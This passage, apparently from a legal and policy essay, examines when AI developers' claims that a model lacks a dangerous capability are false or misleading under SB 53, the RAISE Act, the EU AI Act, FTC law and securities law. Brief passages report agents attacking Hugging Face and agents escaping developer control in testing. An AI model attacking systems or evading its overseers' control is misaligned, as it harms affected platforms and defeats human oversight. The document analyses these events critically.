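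For absence claims, the 80% case is therefore plausible, at least for ordinary readers. In this experiment, a vague message kept most of the effect of a favourable one, although followers may have paid more attention to the leader's actions than to the message. The participants were also students playing for about €14, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a regulator or a biosecurity specialist reads a system card.

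### Why demanding falsifiable claims may not be enough

One remedy for hedging would be to require developers to make claims that evidence could contradict, and punish them when it does. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific statement. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan refutes it. In *Falsifiability* (2008, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011), Olszewski and Sandroni asked whether requiring falsifiable claims can separate experts who know something from those who know nothing.

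A tester, Alice, hires a possible expert, Bob, to deliver a theory that gives the probability of each possible next outcome, based on everything observed so far. The theory must be falsifiable, meaning that whatever has happened so far, it gives zero probability to some later run of events. Alice pays Bob for such a theory and penalizes him if an event he called impossible happens. She can keep testing forever and make the penalty as large as she likes. Bob knows nothing about the subject and judges every plan by its worst possible outcome.

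Any single theory then looks like a bad bet to Bob, since some course of events would refute it. But he can choose his theory at random. Suppose Alice will draw one ball from an urn with balls of up to n colours, and Bob has to call at least one colour impossible. If he picks one colour uniformly at random, he is wrong with probability 1/n, whatever the urn contains. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 100, he expects to profit once there are more than ten colours.

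With more data, Bob can make his risk as small as he wants. Suppose Alice flips a coin every day. Bob picks a random sequence of 11 heads and tails and predicts that the first 11 flips won't match it. He does the same for the next 12 flips, then the next 13, and so on. He never stops making predictions that could fail, but the chance that one ever does is less than one in 1,000. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any reward above zero and any penalty, however large, an ignorant expert can choose falsifiable theories at random so that he expects to gain whatever the data turn out to be, so requiring theories to be falsifiable doesn't screen him out.

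They also show that it can make an informed expert less honest. To collect his reward, Bob has to call one colour impossible even if he has looked in the urn and seen every colour. A rule that accepted only unqualified claims would likewise force a careful developer to write "cannot" when it believes "probably cannot".

Paying Bob when his theory fits the data doesn't screen him out either. Some contracts that punish poor fit do work, and Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with swans. Alice pays Bob a small sum at the start and fines him if a long run of white swans ends with one of another colour. She uses Bob's own theory to set the minimum length of the run, so that the event is very unlikely if his theory is right. An expert who knows the true probabilities accepts, because he will almost never pay the fine. An ignorant expert can't protect himself against every such run, however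 he randomises, so he refuses. If he did accept, he would be fined only if one of those runs happened, a weakness that Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge.

The theorem applies only in part to claims that a capability is absent. Bob succeeds because he chooses what to rule out. If Alice asks whether the next ball will be red, picking a colour at random doesn't help him. Similarly, a developer that must say whether its model crosses a threshold set by someone else can't lower its risk by picking a safer topic. In the running example, the penalty deters a developer that ran only the weakest test from making an unqualified claim that the capability is absent. The penalty can screen out such claims because the question is fixed and the reader, unlike Alice, has a starting estimate of the risk.

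However, developers often write their own thresholds, which gives them some of Bob's freedom. A developer could deny that its model can carry out one particular attack, on one particular system, within four hours and without human help. That claim is falsifiable and very unlikely to be proven false, but it is little evidence of whether the model is dangerous. If the chance of its being false is 1%, the expected penalty is only 0.5. Bounded claims have the same weakness. Stating the task and the assumed user makes a claim checkable, but a developer that chooses both can choose ones that nobody is likely to test.

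### Three kinds of vagueness

A developer may be vague because it is uncertain, as when it reports mixed results and has nothing more precise in its files. Deversi and colleagues note that forcing such a speaker to be exact would give listeners overly precise beliefs. Anthropic said that placing Mythos 5 below its CB-2 threshold was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. This looks like honest uncertainty, since it weakened the company's own claim.

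Strategic coarseness is when a developer leaves out more precise information it has because that information is unfavourable. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life*, discuss this as a form of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. They imagine a house seller who, when asked about water damage, reports that a cup of water once came through a crack in the basement wall, since patched, but omits that the same storm left the roof leaking badly. They warn that if the law punishes lies but not misleading truths, "quasi-truths will flourish". They suggest punishing a palter if it would mislead a high percentage of reasonable people and cause them a consequential loss, though they concede that courts would find this harder to apply than a rule against lies.

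An unfalsifiable claim is one that no later observation could prove wrong. "The model may offer limited help in some circumstances" is an example, because it fits a harmless model and a dangerous one equally well. A developer can write such a sentence in good faith, but readers learn nothing about the model from it.

To tell these apart, a reader can first try to describe a result that would make the statement false. If there is none, the statement is unfalsifiable, whatever the developer intended. Otherwise, the reader can compare the statement with the developer's records from the time. The vagueness was probably strategic if those records would have supported a more precise statement and the missing detail was unfavourable, and it was honest if they would not have supported one.

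Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal files, but they can check whether its public wording becomes more precise when the news is good. The leaders in Tilburg revealed themselves through this pattern. If a system card gave percentages for the dangerous-capability tests a model failed but only vague descriptions for the ones it passed, readers would have reason to suspect that the vague wording hid bad news. One such contrast proves little, since some results are dangerous to publish in detail.

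OpenAI's statement that it lacked "definitive evidence" about GPT-5 barely passes the first check, because only the company's own files could contradict it. Readers can't tell from the sentence alone whether it was honest or strategic. "We cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" fails the first check but is harmless, because a developer gains little by exaggerating the danger.

As Olszewski and Sandroni point out, a statement that gives both an event and its opposite some chance can't be strictly falsified. By that standard, "we put the chance that the model has this capability at 4%" is unfalsifiable, although it is more informative than most unqualified claims. Readers can still check many such statements together. If a developer gives a 4% chance for each of 100 dangerous capabilities and the model turns out to have 20 of them, the estimates were far too low, unless all 20 had a common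 cause.

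## Which laws reach a false or misleading absence claim?

The running example compared three rules: one that punishes every false claim, one that punishes only knowing falsehoods, and one that excuses developers that tested well enough. American law contains versions of all three, and a single sentence in a system card can fall under several at once. The legal claims available depend heavily on who relied on the sentence, because customers, shareholders and people injured because someone else trusted it have different claims. Some laws let only a public official sue.

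### California's ban on false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) deals with absence claims more directly than any other American law in force. Its ban on false statements, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers, which are those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

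Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

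A claim that a model falls below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold clearly concerns this kind of risk, but a claim that it can't help a human hacker may not, because the cyberattack category covers only models acting without meaningful oversight. The definition also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. A developer whose model helped with a weapon could therefore argue that the model only repeated such information, and the court would have to decide how much the model added to what was already available.

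The law exempts a developer's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A lie isn't made in good faith, and a sincere claim based on poor testing may not be reasonable. The law doesn't define "reasonable", so courts would have to decide whether the developer's tests must be good.

Legislators added this exception late, to answer the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). At the same time, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Losing the audits may matter as much as the smaller fine, because an auditor's report would have given courts an outside opinion on the quality of a developer's tests.

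Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53, which is up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. As enacted, the penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones. If a start-up with $400 million in revenue falsely denied that its model can help make a weapon, it could break the law but would not face a fine under SB 53. The law also doesn't specify how to count violations when a developer repeats one claim in a system card, a blog post and a speech.

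A developer's false claim may also go unnoticed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report violations, but legislators removed that protection for contractors, who often do the outside testing.

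The law helps a little with evidence. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results with each new model, so they can't stay completely silent. If they redact a document for security or to protect trade secrets, they must keep the full version for five years. But the law sets no standard for how precise the summaries must be, so a developer can comply with heavily hedged wording.

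OpenAI asked in August 2026 for California's AI law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). These changes would not alter the law's standard for false statements. The legislative session ended ten days after the request.

The AI measures that drew attention that year dealt with other matters, including workplace surveillance and children's safety. The most relevant to absence claims are AB 1405 and SB 813. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), they create a state-recognised framework for AI audits and independent verification organisations. These auditors could eventually supply some of the evidence that SB 53's audit requirement would have produced had it not been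 dropped. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also treats verification as the part of California's approach that most needs building up.

### The exemption in SB 1047

The June 2024 version of SB 1047, SB 53's predecessor, would have rewarded absence claims directly. That version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) contained a "limited duty exemption" for developers that could provide reasonable assurance that their model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. An exempt developer could skip most of the bill's duties, including writing a safety protocol and being able to shut the model down. Developers could claim the exemption before they began training.

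The bill addressed the elicitation gap by counting a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out. It also required the developer to leave a reasonable margin for safety. Alternatively, the developer could show that its model was no more capable in general than another model that had an exemption or manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities.

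A developer claiming the exemption would have had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. Stating them without qualification would have been risky, because California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. The bill reduced this risk by stating that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. It also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties. This provision would not have covered an error revealed when users discovered a capability a year after release.

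Legislators amended the bill four more times that summer, and the version the California Legislature passed in August no longer contained the exemption. The bill's text includes no reason for the removal, but there are some clues in the June draft. Legislators had just replaced a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with the softer "reasonable assurance", which suggests they doubted that anyone could meet the original standard. They had also limited the bill to models costing more than $100 million to train, so fewer small developers needed the exemption. Critics had objected that no developer could vouch for an untrained model, let alone for what other people might later do to it.

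Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and appointed a working group, whose report led to SB 53. Denying a capability does not exempt a developer from the new law's requirements, but it can still exempt the developer from safeguards under its own safety framework, because the developer decides which safeguards each threshold requires.

### New York from January 2027

New York enacted a first version of its RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed and replaced it (New York Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely, in places almost word for word, and probably leaves the same room for reasonable statements made in good faith.

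New York's attorney general can sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a bill summary by PolicyRisk. Private citizens can't sue under the act. The higher repeat penalty is useful against a company that makes similar claims about every new model, but $3 million is very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

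The larger difference from California may be in enforcement. New York is setting up a dedicated office, paid for by developers, in its Department of Financial Services. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began registering developers in November. A week later, the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In the running example, a staffed office would mainly raise d, the chance of discovery. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027.

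### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act regulates how developers test their models and what they tell the Commission, but it contains no general ban on false public statements about a model's capabilities. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document attempts to make them misbehave. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also undertake to draw out a model's capabilities as well as people misusing it realistically could. A developer that tested such a model with only a few simple prompts could therefore be breaking the law even if its claim that the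 model lacks a capability was true.

The EU AI Act has a provision similar to SB 1047's exemption. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, but the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it does not. The developer must support this argument with evidence, and if the Commission rejects it, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking these rules or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's documents or wait for a crime to reveal the capability.

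### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It has to show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. The customers can be businesses.

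The agency also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Lawyers call this requirement substantiation, and it dates from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. How much evidence a company needs depends on factors such as the kind of product, the harm a false claim would cause, the cost of better evidence and what experts would consider adequate. If the company mentions tests, it needs at least the evidence its wording implies.

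The substantiation requirement suits absence claims unusually well because the agency doesn't have to prove that the capability exists. It can instead ask what tests the developer had run when it made the claim. If the developer had run almost none, the claim was deceptive even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

In the running example, suppose a regulator requires a 90% test before a developer makes a flat claim, and fines a developer 100 if it catches it making one without having run that test. A developer with the 50% test makes the claim 85% of the time and gains 8.5 on average, compared with 7.3 with the 90% test. If the regulator inspects 2% of claims, the expected fine is 1.7, which makes the 90% test the better choice for the developer. If that test costs 3 more, the regulator has to inspect about 5%. Under a rule that punishes only false claims, the regulator would have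 to wait for the capability to surface before imposing a fine.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It normally obtains an order to stop, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company disobeys. A 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, also took away the FTC's main way of recovering customers' money directly through the courts.

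A claim also has to matter to customers. A hospital might choose software because of its low error rate, but few people choose a chatbot because it can't design a pathogen. A false absence claim about biological weapons could therefore be very important to the public but make little difference to buyers. The FTC would have an easier case if, for example, a company had sold its model to schools by promising that students couldn't use it to write malware.

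### Two claims that regulators challenged

In December 2024, the FTC challenged an absence claim by IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. The company had advertised its software as having zero gender or racial bias, and had also claimed that people couldn't fool the system with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either claim.

The claim about photos and videos is the closer parallel to an AI developer's absence claim, because both are predictions that future attackers will fail. IntelliVision settled without having to pay a fine. The FTC's order forbids the company to misrepresent its software's accuracy, bias or resistance to such tricks, and requires competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about them.

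Texas used its consumer protection law against Pieces Technologies, whose AI product summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised that the product produced severe hallucinations, or serious invented content, at a rate of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. By the 3/n rule, a test would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations to support the advertised rate with 95% confidence.

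Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or hire an independent auditor. That is very close to requiring a bounded claim. The two settlements illustrate how a regulator might approach an AI developer, but no judge decided whether either company had broken the law.

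California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, so penalties for 400 violations can reach SB 53's $1 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one.

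Private plaintiffs can also use this law, but only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and they can't collect the civil penalties. They can often base a case on a breach of another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue. Whether they could do so with SB 53 is unsettled, because only the attorney general can collect the act's penalty, but the act also preserves rights and remedies under existing law.

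### Investors

Investors who lose money because of a false or misleading absence claim can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. They must show that the claim was a material misstatement or misleading half-truth, that it was made in connection with buying or selling securities, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. In a large public market, courts usually presume reliance, on the theory that the share price reflects public information.

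The hardest element to prove is often scienter, which here means knowing that the claim was false or misleading or, in most courts, being reckless about whether it was. Investors must allege facts that support a strong inference of scienter before they can demand the company's internal documents. Rule 10b-5 is therefore close to the earlier knowledge rule and gives developers a similarly weak incentive to test. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue under the rule, without proving that anyone relied on the statement.

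Investors sued General Motors and its driverless-car company Cruise after a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The case shows how courts distinguish between precise and loose statements. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan allowed claims about the phrase "Level 4 autonomy" to proceed because an industry standard defines it. The court rejected claims about "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that the car had no safety driver.

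An AI capability threshold works much like "Level 4" in this respect. A court might give OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions less weight than an industry standard because the companies wrote them themselves, but the definitions are public and fairly specific. Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise that plain, non-technical language is safer for public statements. That is sensible advice for avoiding a lawsuit, but following it would make an absence claim less informative.

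The same case shows how investors can prove that executives knew a claim was misleading. Cruise suggested in public that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a full account. The court treated the difference between the two accounts as enough, at that stage, to support allegations of falsity and scienter. Similar records are about to become common in AI. Connecticut, for example, now requires large frontier developers to send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. An executive who received such a summary would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know what it said.

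Section 11 of the Securities Act is much stricter for companies selling shares to the public for the first time. It covers material misstatements and omissions in the registration statement, the document a company files before the sale. The company is liable even for an innocent error of fact, so buyers don't have to prove scienter or carelessness. They normally don't have to prove reliance either. This is the closest securities law comes to the earlier falsity rule. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability if they investigated reasonably.

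Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 makes Section 11 newly relevant. Liability begins only when the registration statement takes effect and people buy shares under it. The false statement must also be in that document, and an absence claim in a separate system card usually isn't. But even without the claim, the company may be liable if the registration statement omits a known danger that it had to disclose.

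Damages are based on how far the share price falls below what the buyer paid, with the amount paid capped at the offering price. The company can reduce them by showing that something else caused part of the fall, such as a general drop in AI shares. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and exposure of a false claim cut their value by 10%, it could owe about $2 billion, which is 2,000 times the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation. But buyers can't sue more than three years after the offering, even if the capability is discovered later.

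A statutory safe harbour protects forecasts and other forward-looking statements by publicly traded companies when they give adequate warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings, but the safe harbour would rarely protect an absence claim anyway, because "our model cannot do this" describes the present. Courts can still consider the warnings around a forecast under a separate doctrine, and they treat statements of opinion differently from statements of fact.

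### Customers and injured strangers

These laws offer little help to someone injured by a criminal using an AI model, because that person probably never bought the model or shares in its developer. The ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation may help in a few cases.

The law of negligent misrepresentation usually covers a business that carelessly supplies false information for others to use in their own business. If a developer assured a company that a model couldn't write working exploits, and the company deployed it with few safeguards as a result, the company might sue for its financial losses. It would have to show that the developer was careless in finding or communicating the facts and that it was justified in relying on the assurance. A warning from the developer, such as "our tests may have missed this ability", would weaken the company's case.

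Many states let more people sue when false information leads to physical injury. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, a 1997 California case, school officials had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning accusations of sexual misconduct. A student at his next school alleged that he had molested her. The California Supreme Court allowed her misrepresentation claims to proceed even though she had never seen the references, because the new school had relied on them.

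The references in *Randi W.* resemble an absence claim because they implied that the administrator posed no danger to students. By analogy, people injured in an attack might sue a developer if a laboratory or cloud company had relied on the developer's false absence claim and relaxed its precautions. They would have to show that this decision led to their injuries, which would be very difficult if the attacker simply used a public chatbot. The officials in *Randi W.* also allegedly knew of the accusations against the administrator, whereas a developer may not know that its tests missed anything.

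### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have begun suing AI developers over safety claims, but mostly not over claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and giving dangerous medical advice. Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

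California sued OpenAI on 16 November over an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments (sandboxes).

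These claims concern safeguards and procedure, not what the models could do. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* emphasises the models' advanced hacking abilities and OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered attacks as evidence that the attack was foreseeable. Disclosing a dangerous capability therefore gives a future opponent evidence that the developer knew the risk, even though it avoids a false absence claim.

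California also objects to what OpenAI disclosed afterwards. The company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Whether the lower figure was misleading depends partly on whether OpenAI presented it as complete. The gap also shows how much an official investigation can reveal to outsiders, although the state complains that OpenAI has withheld most of the details. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

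The state brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) doesn't list SB 53 among the claims, and the complaint's title page doesn't cite it. Politico had reported that the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. SB 53's ban on false statements might still cover some of OpenAI's promises, but the state would have to connect them to the statute's narrow definition of catastrophic risk and overcome its good-faith exception. The older law avoids both problems and lets the state seek court orders, restitution, OpenAI's profits from the practices, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

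No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability was false or misleading. IntelliVision and Pieces settled, the Cruise ruling concerned cars and came at an early stage, and California's case has barely begun. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, but that dispute is about whether the company followed its own framework.

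### The laws compared

| Law | Who can sue or fine | What must be wrong | State of mind | Main defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Material statement about catastrophic risk, its management or, for large developers, compliance with the framework | No separate requirement | Good faith and reasonable under the circumstances | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
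| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Much the same as in California | Probably the same | Probably the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Inadequate evaluation or documentation, or misleading answers to a formal request | Intent or negligence | Compliance, or no negligence | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
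| FTC Act, Section 5 | FTC | Claim likely to mislead customers on something that matters to them, or made without a reasonable basis | None | Adequate evidence held before the claim | Order to stop, with fines for disobeying it |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Statement likely to deceive the public | None | Public unlikely to be deceived | Court orders and restitution, plus up to $2,500 per violation in public cases |
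| Rule 10b-5 | Investors who bought or sold, and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Material misstatement or half-truth connected with a securities trade | Knowledge or recklessness | Honest mistake, or losses with another cause | Damages for investors, or penalties and court orders |
| Securities Act, Section 11 | Buyers of shares sold under the registration statement | Material misstatement or omission in that document | None for the company | Buyer knew the truth, or losses had another cause | Loss in share value, measured from no more than the offering price |
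| Negligent misrepresentation | People who relied on the claim and, in some injury cases, third parties | False information | Carelessness | Reasonable care, or unjustified reliance | Damages |

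## If the capability surfaces later, does the law treat the earlier claim as false?

If a developer says without qualification that its model lacks a capability, and the model had it all along, the claim was false from the start. But under most laws, the developer's liability also depends on what it knew, what evidence it had, or how a reasonable reader would have understood its words. The closest precedents concern medicines, plastics and driverless cars.

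Suppose a developer releases a model in January and sells shares to the public that month. In September, outside researchers take the January version, build better software around it, and get it to break into a well-defended test network from start to finish. They use only techniques that were public in January, and nobody has retrained the model, so it had the ability when it was released. Suppose also that the developer made its claim about this ability in the same words in its system card and in the registration statement for the shares. The next table gives three possible wordings.

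| Claim | Wording in January |
|---|---|
| Flat | The model cannot carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network. |
| Hedged | We found no evidence that the model can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network. |
| Bounded | In December we made 300 attempts on simulated networks, with web search on and refusals removed, and the model completed no attack. We believe that one person using public tools could not complete one with it. We did not test what a team could do with tools of its own. |

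### Which day counts

Courts judge whether a statement was true by the facts on the day the speaker made it. If a developer said in January that its model could not attack networks, and a user retrained the model in June to do so, the January claim could still have been true. A developer might also argue that a model "can" do only what somebody knows how to make it do, so a technique invented in August would not count against the January claim.

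A flat claim that a model lacks a capability is false if the model already had it when the claim was made, even if the developer didn't know. The reasoning comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), in which Justice Elena Kagan imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. Her statement is false if a competitor brought out a sharper one a month earlier, even if she hasn't heard about it.

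The September result is also unusually good evidence about January. Investors who accuse a company of exaggerating its technology often can't show what the product could do at the time of the claim. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), a federal court in California dismissed investors' claims that Tesla had exaggerated its cars' ability to drive without human intervention, because the investors lacked specific facts from the time. An AI model's weights don't change unless someone changes them, so a success in September shows what the same weights could do in January. But this evidence is available only if the January version still exists. If the developer has since updated or withdrawn the model, it can argue that the ability came later.

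Before September, nobody could have proved the flat claim false. A civil plaintiff generally has to show that a fact is more likely true than not. In the running example, a null result from even the weakest test leaves a 25.5% chance that the model has the capability, so a jury that accepted those numbers would have to find for the developer. If liability depended instead on what evidence the developer held, the plaintiff wouldn't have to prove that the model has the capability.

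Where a law requires a guilty state of mind, judging the claim as of January helps the developer. The September demonstration shows that the unqualified claim was false, but not that anyone at the company knew or recklessly ignored that. If the company's records don't show this either, the developer could defeat a fraud claim over the statement in its system card. It could still owe damages under Section 11 if the same words appeared in a registration statement, because Section 11 covers even innocent errors.

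### What "we believe" changes

Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

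An opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker doesn't hold it or supports it with a false fact. It can also mislead by what it leaves out. A company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer may mislead investors, because they expect it to have made some real legal inquiry first. It may also mislead them if it writes this against its lawyers' advice. But it doesn't have to mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer objected, leaving out the objection would not make the opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right.

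This ruling favours the bounded claim. Its first sentence reports tests that took place, and the September result doesn't contradict them. The result doesn't contradict the second sentence either, because that sentence is an opinion about one person with public tools, and the researchers were a team of four using their own software. Even if a single researcher had succeeded, the opinion would have been wrong but not an untrue statement of fact, as long as the developer believed it and had based it on reasonable tests.

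Putting "we believe" in front of the flat claim would give it similar protection, as long as the developer had done the testing that investors would expect. Kagan warned that these "magic words" can precede nearly any conclusion and still mislead, but they are useful in practice. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) discusses a suit claiming that the software company GitLab had overstated its AI features. A federal court dismissed the suit in August 2025, partly because GitLab kept writing "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". Three former employees had described gaps in performance but did not identify any feature that fell short.

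Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed with the majority in *Omnicare* about how much investigation a reader should expect behind a stated opinion. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's judgement of how much investigation is enough. On his view, a developer that sincerely thought 20 attempts were adequate would not mislead anyone by writing "we believe". The majority instead asked what a reasonable investor would expect, given the customs of the industry. That test is stricter in principle, but if poor testing is customary in an industry, the standard could be lower for every developer in it.

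A footnote in the opinion gives developers another reason to be vague. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more careful check than "I believe we have enough supply on hand". Similarly, a developer that writes "we believe it would fail in at least 99% of attempts" implies that it ran several hundred attempts, while "we believe it poses little risk" implies much less testing.

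### Scientific conclusions and sales claims

A developer could also argue that its claim is a scientific conclusion, and that other scientists, rather than a jury, should test it. Judge Lynch (2013) accepted a version of this argument in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* The case concerned two rival lung treatments for premature babies. A journal article by consultants to one manufacturer associated the other company's product with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death. The other company sued for false advertising, alleging that the article left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital. It said the data would have shown that the two groups of babies differed in health before treatment.

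Lynch, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, held that the conclusions could not support the suit. Scientists legitimately disagreed on the subject, and nobody alleged that the data were fraudulent. The article accurately described its data and methods, and disclosed the study's weaknesses and the manufacturer's funding. Other scientists could therefore judge the conclusions for themselves. Paediatricians who were officers of the company that sued had also disputed them in letters that the journal published.

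The bounded claim comes much closer to meeting those conditions than the others. The flat claim gives a reader no data or methods to examine. But the analogy is imperfect even for the bounded claim. The hospital data missing from the lung study had been presented at a conference, while an unfavourable test that an AI developer leaves out of a system card may be known only to its staff. The company selling the product also publishes the system card itself, without peer review.

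A system card may in any case count as advertising, which gets less protection. In *Eastman Chemical Company v. PlastiPure, Incorporated*, Judge Elrod (2014) considered a sales brochure saying that a rival's plastic, Tritan, released chemicals that mimic oestrogen. The companies behind the brochure relied on Lynch's ruling. Elrod's court, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, replied that the suit was about statements made to customers without the context of a full study. It upheld an order against the claims because a company can't escape false advertising law merely by choosing a subject that scientists still debate. By that reasoning, the flat claim on a sales page could be challenged even if researchers disagreed about what the model could do.

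The Tritan case also shows that a jury can accept null results as proof of absence. Four laboratories had found no evidence of oestrogenic activity in the plastic, and the rival's experts called most of the opposing tests unreliable. The appeals court thought this was enough for a reasonable jury to find the brochure false. The companies objected that the order let them return to court if new research proved them right, and that a historical fact can't be false one day and true the next. Elrod replied that, under their argument, a company could make any unsupported claim by saying it might prove the claim later.

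An AI developer could rely on this ruling to defend its January tests and attack the researchers' methods in September, but it should not expect the same success. Laboratories can check a test for oestrogenic activity on chemicals known to have it, but nobody has a collection of dangerous models on which to check a test for the worst AI capabilities. A repeatable demonstration of a complete attack would also be much harder to dismiss than a disputed chemical test.

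### Weak signals and half-truths

Suppose that in four of the 300 December attempts, the model reached the last stage of the attack before failing. The developer decides that four near misses are too few to mean anything and writes "we found no evidence".

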